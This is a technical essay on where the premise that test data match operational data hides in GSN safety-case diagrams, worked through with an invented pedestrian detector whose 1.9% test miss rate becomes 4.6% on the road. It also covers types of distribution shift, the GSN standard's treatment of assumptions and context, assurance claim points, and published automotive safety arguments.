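# Where distributional assumptions hide in GSN safety arguments

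## Safety arguments and what a test result takes for granted

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims to the reasoning and evidence behind them. If the system contains a machine-learning component, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, much of the evidence consists of test results. A test result applies in operation only if the operational inputs, their correct labels and the relation between the two follow the distribution the test data came from. This condition is the distributional premise. Every argument from test results depends on it, even if nobody writes it down, and where it appears in the diagram largely determines whether anyone has to support it.

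### Safety cases and GSN diagrams

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call the safety case the most widely used way to show that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements. Analysts start with the requirements on the whole system, examine how each machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component. Independent testers then check the component, and their results become evidence in the argument.

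Regulators now ask for safety arguments for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which follows a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

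GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. It is currently defined by the third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The notation is common in high-risk industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN safety case.

Core GSN has six elements. The examples in the table's right-hand column come from an invented safety case for a pedestrian detector in a car.

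| Element | Shape | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument over each safety requirement on the detector |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Test report: 1.9% of pedestrians missed |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope of a claim, or a reference to it | City streets in dry weather, by day and by night |
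| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the authors deliberately leave without support | The camera lens is clean |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | The 2% limit follows from the hazard analysis of the brakes |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the strategy, goal or solution that supports it, or from a strategy to the goals beneath it. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A reader starts at the top goal and follows the solid arrows down, asking at each goal why it should be true, until the branch ends in a solution. The hollow arrows lead to the conditions under which the claims apply. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself.

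In the invented case, the top goal is that the detector is acceptably safe. The strategy divides this goal by requirement, and one of the resulting goals is the 2% limit on missed pedestrians. A solid arrow leads from that goal to the test report. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that a solution is only a reference to data or results and contains no claim. The report concerns pedestrians in a test set, while the goal above it concerns pedestrians on the road, and only the arrow connects them. Core GSN also has no way to attach an assumption to that arrow or to the solution, because the hollow arrows used to attach assumptions start only from goals and strategies.

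Published arguments take the same step. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contains a small GSN argument for a component that detects cones, with the safety requirement in a context node. The evidence for the goal about the model's performance is a test recall of 95.66%, from 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. (Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, so the miss rate here is 4.34%.) With so many cases the sampling uncertainty is tiny, and the paper adds more uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts such as the quality of the dataset. This is a sensible precaution, but the added uncertainty is a judgement about how much to distrust the recall figure and contains no information on how the cones in operation differ from those in the test.

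### What a test-set error rate estimates

The statistical reasoning behind a test is short. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a university textbook, sets it out in terms of a prediction rule h, an input x and its correct label y. Let the loss ℓ(h(x), y) equal 1 if the rule makes an error and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on new cases, which follow some unknown distribution p(x, y):

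L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Nobody can observe L(h). Testers observe the average loss on n test cases:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If every test case comes from p and nobody used the test cases to choose or tune h, then each term in the sum has expected value L(h), and so does the average. The test-set error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new cases.

Now suppose the operational cases follow a different distribution, q. The test cases still come from p, so their average still estimates the error rate under p. The error rate under q could match it by coincidence, but there is no general reason to expect this unless p and q are the same. Seldin likewise concludes that when new data come from a different distribution, the empirical estimates do not represent the quantity of interest.

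Collecting more test data from p does not help. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a single rule and independent test cases, the probability that the test-set error rate falls short of the true rate under p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 100,000 test pedestrians and an ε of half a percentage point, the bound is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. This is a strong guarantee about sampling error, but it does not depend on q and would be the same even if q had nothing in common with p.

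Deploying a system can break the premise. Seldin's example is a program that learns from past data to predict congestion on a network link. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being valid.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Since p(x, y) covers inputs and labels together, it can change in more than one way. Probability theory allows two factorisations:

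p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. In the other product, p(y) is the frequency of each class and p(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift from these products by holding one factor fixed while its partner changes. With p for the test data and q for operation, they are:

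- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Some inputs become more common or rarer, but the correct label for each stays the same.
- Label shift, also known as prior probability shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Some classes become more common or rarer, but their members look the same as before.
- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same inputs arrive as before, but the correct label for some of them is different.

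Hodge and colleagues use the same three formulas. Their example of covariate shift is a vision model trained only on daytime images and used at night. They also list other causes, including blurred images from a failing camera, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and the export of a car from the United States to Britain, where the roads and vehicles differ. Sampling bias is another cause, and it is a problem for safety work because the cases that matter most can be too dangerous or expensive to collect. The pure forms are idealisations, since a real change may alter several factors at once. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general definition that counts any difference between the two joint distributions as a shift.

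Different kinds of shift affect different figures. A miss rate is an average over pedestrians only, so it depends on p(x | y) for the pedestrian class and not on how common pedestrians are. As an example of label shift, suppose the car with the invented detector moves to a district with twice as many pedestrians, who look the same as before and appear in the same conditions. The detector's miss rate stays at 1.9%, but it misses twice as many people per hour. A safety case that limits misses per hour might then fail, even though one that limits the miss rate would still pass.

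### The invented detector by day and by night

The detector must miss fewer than 2% of pedestrians. It misses 1% of those who appear by day and 10% of those who appear at night. In the test set, 90% of the pedestrians appear by day, which gives an overall miss rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

and the detector passes. On the road, only 60% of the pedestrians whom the car encounters appear by day. The miss rate there is

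0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

and the detector fails, by more than a factor of two. The model is the same in both calculations. So are its miss rates by day and at night, and so is the correct label for every image. Only the mix of inputs has changed, which makes this a covariate shift. Solving for the break-even point shows how little room the test result leaves: the detector meets its requirement only if more than eight-ninths of the pedestrians, about 89%, appear by day.

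The numbers are invented, but real detectors show similar gaps. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images labelled by weather and time of day. The detector's recall for people was about 65% over the whole validation set, 65% on clear days, 58% on rainy nights and about 23% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is imprecise because it rests on only 22 people, 5 of whom the detector found, but no one could have predicted it from the pooled result. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared a vehicle detector's performance in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and also found it least stable at night.

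Daylight can also be the harder condition. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluated a traffic-sign pipeline on more than 2,500 hours of driving and found that it missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night. The paper attributes the difference to cluttered backgrounds, which are visible in daylight and make worn signs hard to see, and to higher daytime speeds, which leave less time to observe each sign. For that pipeline, a test set with too much daylight would overstate the miss rate in operation. Engineers therefore have to measure whether a test result is too high or too low, as well as by how much.

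Anyone who knows the operational mix can correct the test result. Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each case by the ratio of its probability in the target data to its probability in the source data. They present it as a training method, but the same weights work for a test. In the example, each daytime pedestrian gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and each night-time pedestrian gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted miss rate is 0.9 × ⅔ × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 10%, which is again 4.6%. The correction is only as accurate as the 60% figure, which has to come from knowledge of operation. It also holds only if night-time pedestrians on the road resemble those in the test set, so a smaller distributional premise remains within each group.

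Herd and colleagues use a similar weighting. They divide the permitted conditions into situations and weight each situation's result by how often it occurs. For people in BDD100K, the weighted recall equalled the pooled recall, at 65.3%, as it would if the weights came from the dataset's own mix of situations. The uncertainty was about 21 times as large, partly because the method also includes uncertainty about the frequencies. Weights taken from the dataset can expose sparse data, but they cannot show that road conditions differ from those in the dataset.

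### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

The context node of the invented argument gives the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for its use, as city streets in dry weather, by day and by night. Both the test set and the operational traffic fit this description, so the failure at 4.6% occurs entirely inside the ODD.

This follows from how engineers define an ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) quotes the automotive definition, which refers to the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a nearly identical definition for AI components. Under both definitions, an ODD lists conditions but not how often they occur. Hodge and colleagues picture the ODD as a region within everything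 a system could meet, and that region can stay the same while some conditions inside it become more common and others rarer. The operational profile describes these frequencies separately, as the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use.

A runtime monitor might not catch the problem either. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes monitors that detect whether a system is still within its ODD. In the example, every night-time image is within the ODD, so a monitor that checks one image at a time would never raise an alarm, and someone would have to count the images to find the problem.

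*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) is one exception to the usual practice. It gives each parameter a range of admissible values and, "when relevant", a distribution of occurrences over time. An ODD in this style could include the share of pedestrians who appear by day, but only if its writers recognised that share as relevant.

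Concept shift can also happen within an unchanged ODD. Suppose the safety team decides, after the test, that riders of electric scooters count as pedestrians. The images from the road are the same, but the correct label for some of them has changed. If scooter riders make up 5% of the enlarged group, the detector misses all of them, and the rest of the group matches the test set, the miss rate rises to 0.95 × 1.9% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6.8%. Reweighting the old test results by day and night would not reveal this, because their labels follow the old rule. The testers would have to relabel the images. Real datasets also involve choices about class boundaries. For example, BDD100K has separate classes for people and riders.

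### Five places for the premise

The author of a GSN argument can put the distributional premise in any of five places. For the invented detector they look like this:

1. The wording of a goal. A goal might read "The detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians when at least 90% of them appear by day". The test report supports this claim, but the claim covers the road only if the condition holds there. The author could instead write a separate goal, "Pedestrians in operation follow the distribution of the test set", which would need evidence of its own.
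2. A context node. The node might describe the test set as "representative of the ODD". The phrase looks like background information, although the whole inference depends on it.
3. An assumption node. "Operational data follow the distribution of the test data" is then visible to every reviewer and, by the definition of an assumption in GSN, has no support.
4. Another module of the safety case. Authors of large safety cases divide them into modules, which are parts that different teams can maintain separately. The detector's argument may point to a module on data collection for assurance that the test set is adequate. Whether the premise has support then depends on what that module actually argues. An argument that the test set covers both day and night would leave the 90% share untouched.
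5. Nowhere except the link from the test report to the claim. The diagram has the 2% goal, the 1.9% report and an arrow. A reviewer can check the text of every node and find no error, because the doubtful step has no text.

The statement "Operational data follow the distribution of the test data" therefore needs support from traffic counts or other field data when it appears in a goal node, but needs no support in an assumption node. The 4.6% miss rate is the same in either case.

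## The GSN standard: which statements may go unsupported

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* requires support for goals but not for assumptions. Version 3, dated May 2021, was still the version on SCSC's website in July 2026. The standard's definitions of goals, assumptions and context nodes are normative. Its list of common errors is part of the informative guidance on good practice, so an author can ignore the list and still draw a valid diagram.

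### Assumptions, justifications and undeveloped goals

SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". According to the guidance, it can concern the system, the operating context, the users or the environment. The distributional premise is partly about the environment, so an author who writes "Operational data follow the distribution of the test data" in an assumption node is using the node as intended. In a similar example from SCSC, an author who works from a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure) may have to record assumptions about usage, such as the number of operating hours per year. Like the distributional premise, these assumptions concern how often something happens in operation.

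An assumption makes the claim it is attached to conditional. With the oval attached, the 2% goal means that the detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians if operational data follow the distribution of the test data. The test report supports this conditional claim well. But concluding that the miss rate on the road is below 2% also requires the condition to be true, and the diagram has nothing beneath the oval to support it.

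GSN can also show an unsupported claim as an undeveloped goal. A hollow diamond under the goal means that the author has left this line of argument unfinished. An assumption, by contrast, looks finished. Justifications have no support either, but they do not change what a claim means.

A context node or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it there. A justification applies only to its own element, so an author who needs it elsewhere must state or link it again.

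The wide scope of an assumption can cause trouble for the distributional premise. Suppose the author attaches the oval to the top goal, that the detector is acceptably safe. The assumption then covers both the goal about missed pedestrians and a goal about false alarms, although the two may rest on different test sets. If they do, "the test data" has two meanings, and the oval contains two premises, one of which may be true and the other false. SCSC warns of a similar problem with the word "software", which can mean application software at one level of an argument and control software at another. The guidance also lists vague words that need a definition in verifiable terms, including "appropriate", "normal" and "often". "Representative" is not on the list, but it is also vague, because it can mean that a test set includes every condition in the ODD or that it contains those conditions in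 their operational proportions.

### Two errors with context nodes

SCSC gives two examples of context used wrongly, both attached to a goal claiming that a system fails less than once in a million years. In one, the context node refers to the system's fault tree, which is evidence for the failure rate and so belongs in a solution. In the other, the context node states that the system has no common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several components at once. SCSC considers an assumption node more appropriate for this statement.

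A failure rate can depend heavily on such a statement. In a hypothetical system with two redundant channels, each channel fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same year is 1 in a million. If just 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability rises to about 11 in a million. The calculation for each channel is still correct, but assuming independence understates the probability that both fail by a factor of about eleven.

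Both errors are easy to make with test data. A context node that reads "Test set T" is harmless if it only identifies the images a goal refers to. But if the node refers to a sampling report in which the team compares the test set with traffic counts from the city, that report is a reason to believe that the test result applies on the road. Like the fault tree, the report is evidence, and it should appear as a solution beneath a goal that states what it shows.

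The sentence "The test set is representative of the ODD" makes the same error as the common-mode failures example, because it asserts a fact on which the result depends instead of defining a term. SCSC's correction would move it from the rounded context box to an oval marked A, for assumption. A reviewer could find it more easily there, but it would have no more support than before. An author can therefore follow all the guidance on context and still leave the premise unsupported.

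Even this correction would miss some wordings. SCSC requires a noun phrase in a context node that refers to a document or other artefact, and a full sentence in one that explains something. "Representative test set T" is a noun phrase, so it passes as a reference, although the adjective makes the same claim as the sentence "Test set T is representative." A tool that checks only a diagram's syntax would accept it.

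### What a context node asserts

SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps each GSN element to a counterpart in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, publishes this data model so that different tools can exchange safety cases. The mapping separates two kinds of context. Explanatory context, which is a statement, becomes a claim marked "axiomatic", meaning true without argument. Referential context, which points to a document or other artefact, becomes an artefact reference.

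| GSN element | Support in the diagram | Reach | SACM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal with support | Further goals or evidence | Its own claim | Claim, "asserted" |
| Undeveloped goal | Still missing | Its own claim | Claim, "needsSupport" |
| Assumption | None, by definition | Everything beneath | Claim, "assumed" |
| Justification | None | Its own element | Claim, "axiomatic" |
| Context: statement | None | Everything beneath | Claim, "axiomatic" |
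| Context: reference | None | Everything beneath | Artefact reference |

SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) gives an example of each kind of context. Its example of an axiomatic claim is a sentence that names a project's contractors, and its example of an artefact reference is "System design description (Ref Y)".

After the conversion, a tool could list every claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic", giving reviewers an inventory of unsupported statements. The list would include "The test set is representative of the ODD", even if the author had put it in a context node. It would not include "Representative test set T", because an artefact reference is not a claim. A tool that ran SCSC's conversion code unchanged would also omit statements from explanatory context, because the code's rule for them creates a claim but does not mark it "axiomatic".

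Context nodes were already ambiguous before Version 3. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, took an example from the first version of the standard, in which the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context node that refers to the system's definition. The node might be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, an identification of the system, or a pointer to further details. A claim can be false and undermine the argument, whereas an identification is neither true nor false, and the effect of a pointer depends on what the reader looks up. Graydon rules out reading the node as a claim because SCSC's guidance, which is still in Version 3, forbids context that supports the validity of a goal.

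Graydon found the opposite practice in assured safety arguments, a method that adds a separate argument about confidence. In that method, a context node includes two implicit claims, that the thing it names is what the name implies and that it has every property the argument beneath needs. On this reading, "Test set T" includes the claim that T has the operational mix of day and night, because the 2% goal depends on it. If the node only identifies T, it does not include that claim. Two reviewers of the same diagram could therefore disagree about whether it contains the distributional premise.

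A text headed version 2.4 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* draws on Graydon's work and restricts context elements to the form "PHRASE is interpreted as EXPLICATION". For example, "pedestrian" could be interpreted as "person on foot or on an electric scooter", which would settle the labelling rule for scooter riders. "The test set is representative" does not fit the form, since it interprets no phrase. An author could still define "representative" as "containing images from both day and night" and then easily support the claim without addressing the 90% share. The text discourages this by advising against terms whose plain meaning might mislead readers, but the advice is in an informative chapter and is not binding.

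### Goals and away goals

The simplest way to support the premise is to write it as a goal. SCSC's best practice is for the goal directly above a solution to state a property of the evidence itself. For the detector, that goal would read "The detector missed 1.9% of the pedestrians in test set T", which the report establishes almost beyond doubt. The 2% goal about the road then sits one level higher, and the author must explain how a fact about T supports it. A companion goal, "Pedestrians in operation follow the distribution of test set T", would fill the gap. Without it, the author makes what SCSC's guidance calls a "leap of faith", a jump between claims that is too large for a reader to follow.

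In a large safety case, the data team may argue for the companion goal in its own module. The author of the detector module can then use an away goal, which repeats a claim from another module and names that module. When the reasons for a goal or strategy need more than a sentence, SCSC lets authors attach an away goal with a hollow arrow in place of a justification. The premise then appears beside the strategy as background, but an argument in the other module supports it.

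The standard includes a template for arguing that software is acceptably safe. In it, an assumption states that all system hazards have been correctly identified. An away goal states that the ways in which the software may contribute to a hazard are "completely and correctly identified", and it refers to a module of confidence arguments. Both are claims of completeness, and evidence could support either one. The template assumes the first and argues for the second, but nothing in the notation requires this choice.

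### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point (ACP) is a small black square on a link or node. It refers to a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting what is at that point. Version 3 of the standard added ACPs about ten years after Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed them in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, as part of their assured safety arguments, the method that Graydon later analysed. They had seen safety cases grow long and rambling because authors included anything that might bear on safety. They therefore proposed restricting the safety argument to claims about the system and moving the reasons for confidence into a separate argument. They call any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence an "assurance deficit".

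An ACP can go on the arrow between the 2% goal and the test report, where core GSN does not allow an assumption. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, stress tests support the claim that a component can tolerate the forces of operation. The confidence argument has to address whether this type of test is adequate for the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure. For the detector, the same ACP would lead to an argument that a result on test set T applies to the road.

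Context can have ACPs in two positions. An ACP on the hollow arrow to the node "Test set T" concerns whether T is appropriate for this goal, including whether it has the operational mix. An ACP on the node itself concerns whether T is trustworthy, for instance whether its labels are correct and its files intact. The distinction is useful for test data because a team could have excellent evidence that the labels are correct and none about the mix.

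In a confidence argument that follows Hawkins and colleagues, the author gives reasons to believe the assertion, shows that the search for assurance deficits was adequate, and argues that the remaining deficits are acceptable. A remaining deficit is acceptable only if significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit.

Suppose nobody knows what share of pedestrians on the road appear by day. The detector fails its requirement if that share falls below about 89%, just over one percentage point below the test set's 90%, so the author cannot claim low sensitivity. The author could still argue that a traffic count would be unlikely to find a daytime share below 89%, but making that argument honestly requires some knowledge of the traffic.

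The pattern does not guarantee honesty, though. The same paper illustrates the method with an invented insulin pump, and one deficit is that patients might have altered their pumps. The argument against counter-evidence is that the patients are generally responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. A detector team could similarly write that there are no reports of a change in the mix of pedestrians, which means very little if nobody has counted the pedestrians.

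The insulin pump example comes close to the distributional premise in another place, a context node that refers to details of "diabetic patient types & usage environments" and has an ACP on the arrow leading to it. Hawkins and colleagues note that use outside the expected environments might invalidate the safety claim. They ask for confidence that the details are accurately documented, but accurate documents could list every type of patient without giving the share of each. They do not develop this confidence argument. SCSC reuses the example with separate ACPs for the appropriateness and the trustworthiness of the patient details, but works out only the arguments about the pump's design documents.

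Hawkins and colleagues accept that writing a confidence argument for every assertion in a large safety case may be impractical, and advise starting with the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. When a requirement rests mainly on test results, the distributional premise should be among the first.

### An ACP on an assumption

An ACP on an assumption looks like a contradiction, because it refers to support for a statement that by definition has none. SCSC's documents are inconsistent about whether GSN allows it. The standard permits ACPs on nodes that refer to an artefact, such as solutions and context nodes. An assumption is a statement and refers to no artefact, so this wording appears to exclude it. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of SCSC slides from the same month as the standard, expressly includes assumptions and justifications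 in a table but uses the narrower wording on another slide.

An author can get around the restriction by putting the black square on the arrow leading to the assumption instead of on the oval itself. The standard permits this because ACPs may go on any hollow arrow, including one that leads to an assumption. Hawkins and colleagues intended ACPs to apply to assumptions as well, because they regard both context nodes and assumptions as contextual information whose appropriateness needs an argument.

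The contradiction disappears if "unsubstantiated" means only that the safety argument contains no support for the statement. The support can then go in the confidence argument, while the statement remains an assumption in the main diagram. This convention is workable, but a reviewer who sees an oval then has to look for a black square before concluding that the premise lacks evidence. If a team already has traffic counts, it would be plainer to write the premise as a goal with the counts as its solution.

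### Challenges, module interfaces and patterns

Reviewers can challenge an assumption in the diagram itself. Version 3 added a dialectic extension, in which a dashed arrow marks a challenge from a goal or solution. SCSC allows challenges to any element, including assumptions, and to any link. If traffic counts show that 60% of pedestrians appear by day, a reviewer can add a solution citing the counts and draw a dashed arrow from it to the assumption. If the challenge succeeds, a cross over the oval marks the assumption as defeated. The argument's author may respond with a counter-challenge, for example that the counting equipment was faulty, and if that succeeds, the cross is removed.

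SCSC warns that people tend to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. The detector's test report is accurate, since the detector did miss 1.9% of the pedestrians in the test set. A reviewer should therefore challenge the assumption or, if the author wrote none, the arrow between the report and the 2% goal.

A defeated assumption does not automatically defeat the claims that depend on it. SCSC leaves that decision to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. A finished diagram may retain some challenges as accepted doubts. The extension also depends on someone finding counter-evidence or building a counter-argument, so an unchecked assumption has no cross and looks the same as one that survived scrutiny.

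Different teams or companies may write different modules of an argument. A module's interface lists the parts that others may use, and SCSC requires it to include all the context, assumptions and justifications that apply to each published goal, even those attached higher up in the module. A supplier may hide the rest of its argument for commercial reasons. The supplier of the detector could therefore keep its test report private, but would have to publish the assumption about operational data with the 2% goal.

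The team that uses the goal must then check that the two modules are compatible. In SCSC's example, a goal must hold seven days a week, but the supporting module's context limits it to Monday to Friday. The support is invalid, even if the evidence for those five days is good. A vehicle team that expects 60% of pedestrians to appear by day would find the same kind of conflict with a detector module that assumes 90%. The check covers only what the supplier wrote down, so if the supplier left out the 90% assumption, or wrote only "day and night", the two modules would appear to match.

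GSN users also publish argument patterns, which are reusable diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. SCSC is stricter about assumptions in patterns. Each pattern should have a description whose "Consequences" field lists the work that remains after someone uses the pattern, including "assumptions that need to be discharged", meaning shown to hold. If a pattern assumes representative test data, this field should include the task of showing that the test data for the user's own system is representative. The standard has no equivalent field for a finished safety case, where an assumption can stay undischarged indefinitely.

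### Four versions of the detector argument

The invented detector argument can be drawn in four ways. In each, the test report gives a miss rate of 1.9%, and the city's traffic counts put the daytime share of pedestrians at 60%.

The barest diagram has only the 2% goal, the test report and the arrow between them, so a reviewer has to think of the objection without help from the diagram. SCSC's review criteria help. One is relevance, which SCSC illustrates with test evidence from an earlier version of a piece of software. Test evidence from a different mix of pedestrians has the same defect. Another is robustness, which matters here because a result of 1.9% only just meets a limit of 2%. The reviewer might also ask whether the report could be true and the claim false. SCSC's example is a driver at 80 mph who seems to be breaking the speed limit until it turns out that the road is private.

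In the next version, a context node (a rounded box) beside the 2% goal reads "The test set is representative of the ODD". The reviewer can now object that this is a claim, which does not belong in a context node, and that "representative" is undefined. The author may reply, correctly, that the test set includes dry city streets by day and by night, as the ODD does. The 90% share would still be unsupported, so the reviewer has to ask specifically about proportions, not just representativeness in general.

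Suppose the author accepts the criticism and replaces the box with an oval marked A, which reads "Operational data follow the distribution of the test data". The reviewer can no longer complain that the statement lacks support, because assumptions don't need any. The reviewer still has good grounds to object that the statement is false, citing the traffic counts, or that the claim has become too narrow to be useful. SCSC's example of such a claim is that a system "is safe on Tuesdays". But if the city had no traffic counts, the reviewer would have little evidence against the assumption. The standard does not limit how important an unsupported assumption may be.

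The last version has a strategy beneath the 2% goal, which combines the miss rates by day and at night according to the share of pedestrians in each. Three goals follow:

- The detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day.
- The detector misses 10% of pedestrians at night.
- At least 90% of pedestrians in operation appear by day.

The test report supports the two miss rates. The traffic counts should support the daytime share, but they show 60%, so the author cannot complete the argument. Here, SCSC advises authors to weaken the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then revise every claim above it. With a daytime share of 60%, the top claim becomes a miss rate of 4.6%, which is too high for the brakes. The engineers could improve the detector until it misses fewer than 3.5% of pedestrians at night, which would bring the overall rate below 2% at the observed mix. They could also restrict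 the car to daytime, when the miss rate is 1%.

A reviewer can object to this version as well. The night-time pedestrians in the test set may stand under brighter street lamps than pedestrians on the road do. The traffic counts are also a sample. If the city counted only in June, when the evenings are light, the daytime share in December will probably be below 60%. The author then has to commission a winter count or add an assumption that the June figure holds all year.

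## Pedestrian recognition and chassis control: premises in a safety contract

Simon Burton and Lydia Gauerhof, then both at the car-parts supplier Bosch, worked with various colleagues on GSN arguments for machine learning in cars. Their publications from 2017 onwards describe a component by a safety contract, which states what the component guarantees when certain assumptions about its environment hold. In the first of these arguments, the assumptions include how often each kind of object occurs on the road. Two years later the group wrote the contract as a formula that has no term for these frequencies.

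### Assumptions about the road in 2017 and 2018

The 2017 argument is for a neural network that detects objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid collisions. Its top goal is that the risk from "functional insufficiencies" is acceptable. These are failures that occur without a fault in the hardware or program code, such as when the detector overlooks a pedestrian in fog. The detector's contract rests on three kinds of assumption. The first is that neural networks are capable of the task, the second is that the inputs are good enough, and the third concerns the operational profile, for example "the types and occurrence distribution of objects".

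This assumption is close to the distributional premise, but it is only a placeholder without figures. The same argument includes the goal that the detector is robust against distributional shift. The accompanying text calls such shift inevitable in most open environments, because drivers adapt to automated cars and the appearance of pedestrians and vehicles changes. An author can assume a distribution at release and claim robustness against later shift without contradiction, but must then state how much shift the detector can tolerate.

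The 2017 proposal is to check the assumption in use by comparing the distribution of detected objects with the assumed one. This would work well for the invented detector. If 60% of pedestrians on the road appeared by day, about 62% of its detections would be in daytime, compared with 91% under the test mix. The method is weaker in conditions where the detector misses most pedestrians. If 20% of pedestrians appeared in fog, and the detector found 23% of them, as in the test by Herd and colleagues, but 65% of everyone else, only 8% of the detections would come from fog.

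Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018) presented a more detailed argument for a pedestrian detector in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*. Gauerhof's doctoral dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), reprints it in full. The argument divides the risk by three causes. A specification may cover only part of what the detector must do (underspecification), engineers may rely on unwritten knowledge (the semantic gap), or invalid assumptions may lead to an unintended function (the deductive gap).

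The table lists the context and assumption nodes in the two arguments that bear on the environment or the data.

| Year | Statement | Node | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Functional and performance requirements on the detector | Context | A system-level argument, outside the paper's scope |
| 2017 | Operational profile, such as how often each type of object occurs | Assumption | Vehicle tests and monitoring in use, both only proposed |
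| 2017 | Attributes of the inputs, such as enough camera resolution to detect people 100 m away | Assumption | Vehicle tests, only proposed |
| 2018 | "Assumptions on the environment" | Assumption | A linked document, with review, analysis and monitoring proposed |
| 2018 | Results in benchmark contests show the potential of neural networks for classification in general | Assumption | None |
| 2018 | The intended functionality is well understood and described | Assumption | No justification, but two other branches of the argument aim to establish it |
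| 2018 | The refined specification of the detector | Context | The same two branches |

The benchmark assumption, that results on contest images also hold for other images, is a distributional premise about a different set of data. Nothing in the 2018 argument supports it, but little depends on it because it only helps explain the choice of a neural network.

The environmental assumptions appear twice in the diagram. They are in an assumption node near the top, and further down, "explicit assumptions on environment" is one of the items of evidence for the goal that the environment is sufficiently well known. A list of assumptions is evidence that the team has thought about the environment, and it gives reviewers something to check. It cannot show that the assumptions are true, so this goal also needs the results of the proposed reviews and monitoring.

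Claims about data are goals in the 2018 diagram, which is better than hiding them in context nodes. One goal is that the discrepancy between the real environment and its description is sufficiently small. The proposed evidence includes an evaluation of how similar reality is to the specification of the validation data, and traffic counts could serve as evidence here. Another goal is that the data set is sufficient, and the evidence includes the distribution of attributes within the training, test and validation sets. That distribution could show that 90% of the test pedestrians appear by day, but the team would still have to find out the share on the road. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton did not evaluate any of these targets, since the results would depend on the system, task and environment.

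They also qualify what "representative" means. Validation data should represent real situations but need not match how often each occurs, because dangerous situations may be rare and still require thorough testing. This is sound advice for finding faults, but it means that the overall error rate in such data no longer estimates the error rate on the road, even though the paper's example requirements limit missed pedestrians per 1,000 frames. If the invented detector's testers used equal numbers of daytime and night-time pedestrians, they would measure the night-time miss rate more precisely, but the pooled miss rate would be 5.5%, compared with 4.6% on the road. They could recover the road rate only by reweighting their results with the operational mix.

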